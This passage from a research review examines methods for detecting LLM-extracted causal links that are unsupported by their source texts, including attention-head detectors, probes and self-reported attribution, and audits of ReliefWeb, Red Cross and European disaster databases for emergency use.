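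Their detector adds up the feed-forward scores and subtracts the copying scores. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data, and 0.67 to 0.84 on Dolly. Dolly includes some information extraction, but the main results don't separate it from the other tasks.

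A high feed-forward score is also ambiguous for implied causes. Inferring the ambulance link and guessing the outage link each take stored knowledge, so a detector that penalises any use of it might flag both.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, replaced the source documents with random ones and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They combined this with a measure of how late in the layers the prediction settled, which they took as a sign of stored knowledge. Their method does not require choosing particular heads or layers. The table gives the AUC of their method, the copying-head method and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words. Each cell lists the figure for RAGTruth first, then the figure for HalluRAG, a set of questions and answers.

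| | Random documents | Copying heads | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.91 |
| **Llama-2-13B** | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.77, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.92 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 0.74, no data | 0.75, no data | 0.71, no data |

The results on HalluRAG look excellent, but the last column shows that uncertainty alone did almost as well as the full method for Llama-2-7B. Many of the hallucinations in that set were therefore probably answers for which the model's uncertainty was high. Uncertainty is seldom high for the claim that floods cause power cuts, so the outage link would be harder to catch.

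The method also assumes that the documents contain enough information to answer the question, whereas the Mill Road post never gives the cause of the power cut. The detector in *RAGognizer* (2026) reached an AUC of 0.94 when the text contradicted what the model had learned, but only 0.69 when there was no text. A post that leaves out the cause may be closer to the second case.

### Probes trained to tell text from memory

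A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an output from the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. To train one, researchers need outputs that they know came from either the text or the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created these from Wikipedia passages. They removed names the model could recall without the passage, so that it had to use its memory, and left in names it couldn't recall, so that it had to use the text.

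Probes for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored an F1 of up to 0.96 on new passages. They also transferred to two other sets of questions, with 92% to 99.6% accuracy. One of those sets came with passages and the other didn't, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a passage. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing questions the models could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

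A harder test, closer to the Mill Road problem, used passages that contained the answer's exact words in an unrelated context, much as the post mentions "water" and "power" without connecting them. The score of a simple linear probe fell to 0.72, and that of a more complex one fell to 0.54, close to chance. The matching words apparently caused both drops. The probes also work best when the answer is a single name, so they may work less well for causal links, which have at least two parts and a direction.

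Activations can also help show whether a model saw a document in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared activations with and without a passage in the prompt. They used the difference to separate older Wikipedia passages, which the models had probably seen, from newer ones. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, while methods based on the passage's probability alone scored no more than 0.60.

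A similar test might show whether an open model had trained on the official report on Hurricane Irma, but it couldn't show that a particular link came from the report. Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify the source of a single output.

It takes less work to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four open models answer that question. The models read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. When the researchers removed or replaced the document after the answer, the report never changed, even though the models could quote the new document. But when the researchers copied in the internal state from another run with the same question and answer but a different document, the report followed the copied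 state every time.

The model therefore bases its report on a trace left while it was answering, without checking the text again. The trace may show only that relevant text was available. When a document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, though they would have answered "Paris" without it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so the experiment can't show how often such reports are right. An extractor's claim that a link came from the post is weak evidence that it did, and even weaker evidence that the post supports the link.

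### Access, cost and transfer

Most of these methods need more access than a commercial service usually gives. In the table, a run means processing the prompt and the output once.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Log-odds comparison** | Probability of a chosen answer | Two runs per link |
| **Deleting sentences** | Probability of a chosen answer | 32 or more runs per statement |
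| **Learned attention weights** | Attention weights | About 64,000 runs to train, then less than half a run per output |
| **Copying heads and feed-forward networks** | Attention weights and activations | Choosing and weighting the parts for each model |
| **Random documents** | All next-word probabilities, and activations | An extra run per output, with no training |
| **Trained probe** | Activations | About 25,000 examples per model, then very little |

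Deletion takes less compute on short posts than the table suggests. A three-sentence post has only eight possible subsets of sentences, so a tester can run them all.

Of the three models in the hurricane experiment, an outside researcher could use the last four methods only on Mistral-7B. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 also reason before they answer, which complicates even the log-odds comparison. If the reasoning contains "the flood probably cut the power", deleting the post but keeping the reasoning will barely change the answer. The tester has to delete the reasoning too, or trace its influence separately, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with a small reasoning model.

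A small open model can stand in for a closed one. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on signals from Qwen3-0.6B and applied them successfully to responses from GPT-4.1-mini. Yeh and colleagues also found that one model could often detect hallucinations in another's output about as well as in its own. However, these signals reflect how the stand-in processes the post and the relation. They may help determine whether the post supports the relation, as an external verifier would, but they can't show what influenced GPT-4.1-mini.

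Extraction developers have begun to use internal signals too. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system in which a model locates each extracted value on the page, and that single pass also provides separate confidence signals for every field. This approach works better for a date or an invoice number than for the outage link, because a connection missing from the text has no location to mark.

None of the AUC figures above comes from a test on causal relations, so they are at best a rough guide to performance on disaster posts. Even a detector that kept an AUC of 0.80 on these posts would make many mistakes. Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 links, 100 of them unsupported, and the detector's scores for supported and unsupported links follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10% of the supported links would catch about 46 of the unsupported ones and wrongly flag 90 supported ones.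 An agency could use such scores to decide which links a person reads first, but deleting every flagged link would remove about two supported links for each unsupported one.

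## Audits of disaster and humanitarian databases

Researchers have used language models to turn thousands of disaster reports and news stories into databases. To evaluate three recent ones, researchers had people label or check a sample, which can show how often an extractor is wrong on real documents but not why. They did not measure how much the text influenced each record.

### Cash aid in ReliefWeb reports

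ReliefWeb is a United Nations website that collects reports from aid agencies, governments and the media. Zhang and Oussalah (2026), in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, searched it for "cash assistance", or giving people in a crisis money instead of goods. They kept 8,029 English reports from 2000 to 2024 on floods, droughts, epidemics and earthquakes, and extracted the outcomes that the reports attribute to cash, such as better access to food.

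The extractor calls a model twice for each report. In the first call, the model lists the outcomes of cash aid and copies a supporting snippet for each. In the second, it uses the snippets, with the full report still available, to label the direction of each effect (increase, decrease or no clear change) and the strength of the evidence (weak, moderate or strong).

Experts annotated 100 randomly chosen reports and found 220 relations, or 2.2 per report. The table shows how many relations three models returned per report, with and without an instruction to extract only the effects of cash aid.

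| | No restriction | Cash aid only |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-Plus** | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 10.5 | 1.6 |

Most of the excess relations in the first column were probably off-topic rather than hallucinated. In an invented example, a long report might say that cash helped families buy food and that new wells reduced cholera. The text supports the relation about wells, but experts looking for the effects of cash would leave it out. On medical texts, which stray less from their topic, unrestricted prompts returned 3.7 to 5.0 relations against an expected 3.1. The excess alone is therefore not evidence that the models drew on prior knowledge. Some of the extra relations may also have been unsupported, but Zhang and Oussalah don't report checking them against the text.

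An extractor can return the right number of relations even when some of them are wrong. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts' count almost exactly, but its F1 for outcomes was between 77 and 89 across the restricted versions of the extractor.

Qwen-Plus scored highest of the three, at 90.7 overall. This figure is a weighted average of the F1 scores for intervention, outcome, direction and strength, so it doesn't mean that the text supports 91% of the records. Zhang and Oussalah don't report checking whether the snippets were genuine, for example by quotation matching, or whether they supported the relations. They suggest more explicit checks of faithfulness to the evidence as future work.

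Qwen-Plus then processed the whole collection and returned 19,568 records. The experts' rate of 2.2 records per report would have given about 17,700. If the annotated sample is typical, roughly a tenth of the model's records are surplus, or more if it also missed records it should have returned. However, a sample of 100 reports is too small to be sure of a difference that size.

### The Level of Evidence score

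Zhang and Oussalah next asked whether the records agreed about food. They sorted them into 20 contexts, each combining one of the four disaster types with one of five types of source, such as droughts in reports by charities. A fall in "food insecurity" counted as a positive effect, like a rise in "food security". Strong evidence had a weight of 2, moderate evidence 1 and weak evidence 0. One context had no usable records, and for each of the other 19 they calculated:

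> Positive share = (weight of positive records + 0.1) ÷ (weight of all records + 0.3)

They did the same for "no change" and "negative", and averaged each share over the 19 contexts. The Level of Evidence score rescales the largest average, so that an even three-way split scores 0 and complete agreement scores 1:

> Level of Evidence = (largest share − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3)

The average positive share was 0.91, which gives (0.910 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.865.

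Despite its name, the Level of Evidence score measures agreement and is almost unaffected by the amount of evidence. A context with a single strong positive record has a positive share of 2.1 ÷ 2.3 = 0.913. If all 19 contexts each contained only one such record, the score would be 0.87, slightly above the published figure. The real contexts presumably contain many more records, but a reader can't tell that from the score.

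Counting every context equally stops the largest ones from dominating, but it gives the smallest ones a lot of influence. Academic and media reports supply about two fifths of the contexts, and therefore of the score. Only nine of the 100 annotated reports came from those sources, far too few to estimate the extractor's error rate on them.

### One model labelling every context

Agreement across 19 contexts is most convincing when errors in one context are independent of errors in the others. Here, Qwen-Plus labelled every report. If its training biased it towards finding that cash aid improves food supply, it may have added or misread that relation in all 19 contexts, and the agreement would overstate the evidence. The design makes this error possible, but nobody has shown that it occurred.

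Suppose each context contains 100 reports. Fifty state how cash affected food, with 30 reporting a positive effect, 10 a negative effect and 10 no change. The other 50 mention cash and food without connecting them. Ignoring the weights and small constants, the score depends on how the model treats these other 50 reports.

| The 50 reports that state no effect | Positive share | Level of Evidence |
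|---|---|---|
| **The model leaves them out** | 60% | 0.40 |
| **It picks a direction at random** | 47% | 0.20 |
| **It always answers "positive"** | 80% | 0.70 |

Random errors make the contexts look less consistent, but a shared expectation has the opposite effect. Adding more contexts won't correct this if the same model labels them all.

The published score is so high that a moderate number of invented records would hardly change it. If a tenth of the records were invented and all of those were positive, the positive share among the rest would be (0.91 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.90, and the score would be 0.85. That share would fall to 60% only if more than three quarters of the records were invented, which the expert annotations make very unlikely.

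The greater risk is that people treat the 19 contexts as independent confirmations. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of observations and *r* is the average correlation between them. If the errors in the 19 contexts had an average correlation of 0.5, averaging the contexts would reduce error only as much as averaging about two independent ones.

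Researchers could check this with an evidence-removal test. They would collect reports from all 19 contexts, select those that mention both cash aid and food, delete every statement about the effect of one on the other, and run Qwen-Plus with the same prompts. Any cash-and-food records it still returned would show which direction the model tends to assign without textual evidence. A second set of reports, with the stated effects reversed, would show whether it labels harmful effects as readily as helpful ones.

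Comparing Qwen-Plus with the study's second extractor would be a poor substitute, because Zhang and Oussalah trained that extractor, a small Llama model, on Qwen-Plus's output. It scored 94.2 against the expert labels but may have learned the same bias.

Some of the agreement may also come from the reports themselves. Zhang and Oussalah warn that organisational incentives can affect what appears on ReliefWeb, and an agency that wants its cash programme renewed has a reason to report the programme's successes. The database could then be unreliable evidence of whether cash programmes work, even if the reports supported every record.

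### Impacts in Red Cross reports

A disaster database can contain causal claims even when it isn't presented as a causal graph. *ROUGE* (Hasbini, Severino and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout to extract 14,138 impacts from 716 Red Cross and Red Crescent reports published between 2016 and 2025. Each record gives the type of impact, such as deaths or damaged roads, a number if there is one, the place, the dates and the hazards that caused it.

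*ROUGE* compares the model's records with hand-made labels and reports a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.8. At that precision, about 4,200 of the 14,138 records would have no match in a hand-labelled version. An abstract by Severino, Hasbini and colleagues (2026), also titled *ROUGE*, describes an earlier version of the database and gives a precision of 0.3 to 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the type of impact.

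The overall figures are a poor measure of whether the causes are right, because the hazard has little weight in the matching. For impacts with a number, the field weights total 46, including 12 each for the type of impact and the unit but only 2 for the hazard. A record that listed an earthquake as the cause of a flood's damage, but was otherwise correct, would score 44 out of 46.

The hand labels are also a doubtful standard for judging extracted causes. The project's labelling instructions, *Guidelines for the identification of events in reports*, require at least one hazard as the cause of every impact and add, "If unsure, write several hazards". A labeller therefore cannot record that the report doesn't give a cause. When it doesn't, an extractor that correctly leaves the field empty will disagree with the label, even though one that guesses a likely hazard may match it.

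The model's own instructions are less clear. Under the hazard prompt, the model must identify which hazards "caused" the impact and may return null, but one rule restricts the field to values from the list of hazards. A model that follows this rule strictly would never use null. Removing the contradiction and letting human labellers enter "not stated" would make the hazard field much easier to evaluate.

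Hasbini and colleagues warn that the database may record general context as an impact. In a hypothetical case, a report on a flood might mention that half the district has no clean water. If the shortage began years earlier, a record that lists it as flood damage gives it a false cause, even though the shortage is real and the report describes it.

In making such an error, the model may have relied on a learned association between floods and water pollution, filled in a hazard because the prompt called for one, or misread the dates. The record would count as wrong against the hand labels in every case. The 4,200 unmatched records may not all be inventions, because the database also contains duplicates and labellers can miss things.

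Finding the explanation requires rerunning the model on the same report with one thing changed, such as the hazard prompt or the sentence about water. The ReliefWeb study could attribute most of its excess to off-topic relations only because it ran extraction on the same reports with and without the restriction to cash aid.

### Causal graphs made from news summaries

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a database of causal links from news coverage. *Turning Global News into Disaster Insights* (Ronco, Bandelli and colleagues, 2026) describes summaries, called storylines, and graphs for more than 3,000 disasters between 2014 and 2024. According to PreventionWeb's *Dataset uses AI and disaster news to fill in knowledge gaps*, the graphs could help emergency planners anticipate knock-on effects, such as heavy rain that damages crops and spreads disease.

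Slides published with Fioravanti, Essenfelder Hrast and Toreti's *Empowering Disaster Risk Management with eXplainable AI* (2025) show how the links arise:

1. Software retrieves the most relevant news from the four weeks after a disaster.
2. A model uses the news to complete a factsheet, with headings such as "key drivers", "main impacts" and "recommendations".
3. A second prompt turns the resulting storyline into a graph, in which every link is either "causes" or "prevents".

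In the third step, the model works from the storyline, not the articles, so anything the summary added or distorted can become a causal link.

The slides' example, a 2015 heatwave in Pakistan, shows how this could happen. The factsheet lists power outages both as a driver that made the heat's effects worse and as a main impact. Listing them under "main impacts" implies that the heat caused them, but the entry describes them only as disrupting daily life and worsening the heat. A model reading the entry could easily add the pair (heatwave, power outage), even if no article had reported that the heat caused the outages.

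The "prevents" links carry a similar risk. The same factsheet recommends heat action plans and early warning systems, standard advice that a model could give without reading any news. If the second prompt turned this advice into a link from heat action plans to fewer deaths, the graph would present a recommendation as something reporters had observed.

The data record, the Joint Research Centre's *crisesStorylinesRAG* (2026), includes a check in which six experts judged whether the storyline supported each of 1,000 randomly chosen links. Neither the record nor the slides describe a comparison with the news articles, so the check as described can find links that the storyline does not support, but not errors in the storyline itself.

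The difference could be large. If the articles supported 90% of the causal claims in the storylines, and the storylines supported 90% of the links, the experts would report 90%, but only about 81% of the links would have support at both steps. A second check would take fairly little work, since only the links that the experts had already accepted would need to be compared with the articles.

PreventionWeb reports that disaster professionals at a workshop in Brussels in June 2025 confirmed the accuracy and practical relevance of the results. Their approval suggests that the graphs make sense, but it doesn't show that the articles support each link.

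The project's online dashboard also lets users add a new factor to a disaster and generate a "plausible scenario". Planners want prior knowledge here, because no article can describe an event that hasn't happened. But the dashboard needs to label links from scenarios clearly, so nobody later mistakes them for links from the news.

### Use in emergencies

Emergency managers use language models, though public evidence doesn't show that they rely on extracted causal graphs. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, most of them American. Some participants used language models to combine information and draft incident action plans, sometimes through personal accounts. Officials worried about accuracy and the loss of human oversight.

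Adoption of AI in emergency management still seems to be at an early stage. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI products that could support this work in the United States, but concluded that most state and local emergency offices had barely begun to adopt them. They did not study how well the products performed, and they list as an open question whether language models can do emergency management tasks effectively.

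The closest documented case is the "AI Situation Room" at iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, which Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026) describe in *From Data to Decisions*. The system collects evidence, proposes alternative interpretations and attaches a confidence level to each. iMMAP has piloted it to help set operational priorities, with human analysts involved at critical stages. The abstract reports that the system reduced mental overload but gives no error rates. *Disaster storylines and knowledge graphs from global news with large language models* lists decision support during emergencies only as a potential benefit of the European graphs.

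No public record appears to describe harm that resulted from an extractor inventing a cause, though there are records of other kinds of harm involving AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) describes people using AI to create false flood reports, which caused panic and disrupted emergency work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) reports that the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that alerts had been cancelled after an earthquake off Russia.

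The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. If a coordinator sent pumps to a dry substation because of a link that the source posts didn't support, the mistake would probably be logged as a wrong first assessment. Someone would have to compare the link with the posts to discover the extractor's error.

### What human reviewers need to see

Guidance for aid workers generally recommends human review. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) warns that AI without human guidance can produce plausible but false information and miss what is happening on the ground. It reports that 75% of humanitarian workers use AI tools regularly, while fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* (2026) gives humanitarian organisations a broader framework for governing AI, with tools and worked examples.

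Among the researchers who build the databases, Zhang and Oussalah advise against basing operational decisions on their output alone and recommend human review, especially of contested or ambiguous claims. Hasbini and colleagues advise users to check the source excerpts when in doubt and to consult the original reports.

Reviewing only doubtful records could miss many invented causes, because links such as flooding causing a power outage look plausible to people too. It would be safer for reviewers to read the post and write down any cause it gives for the outage before they see the model's answer.

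Citations can make audits faster, but only if they are correct. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a crisis and cites its sources. The system's citation precision and recall were just above 76%, so nearly a quarter of its citations probably didn't support their answers.

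Few agencies could review every record. Reviewing the 14,138 Red Cross impacts at one minute each would take about 236 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Greenberg and Anderson note that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee. An agency of that size could still check the few links that a decision depends on. For example, before the agency sends pumps to the east side, one person can read the posts behind the outage link and phone the utility.
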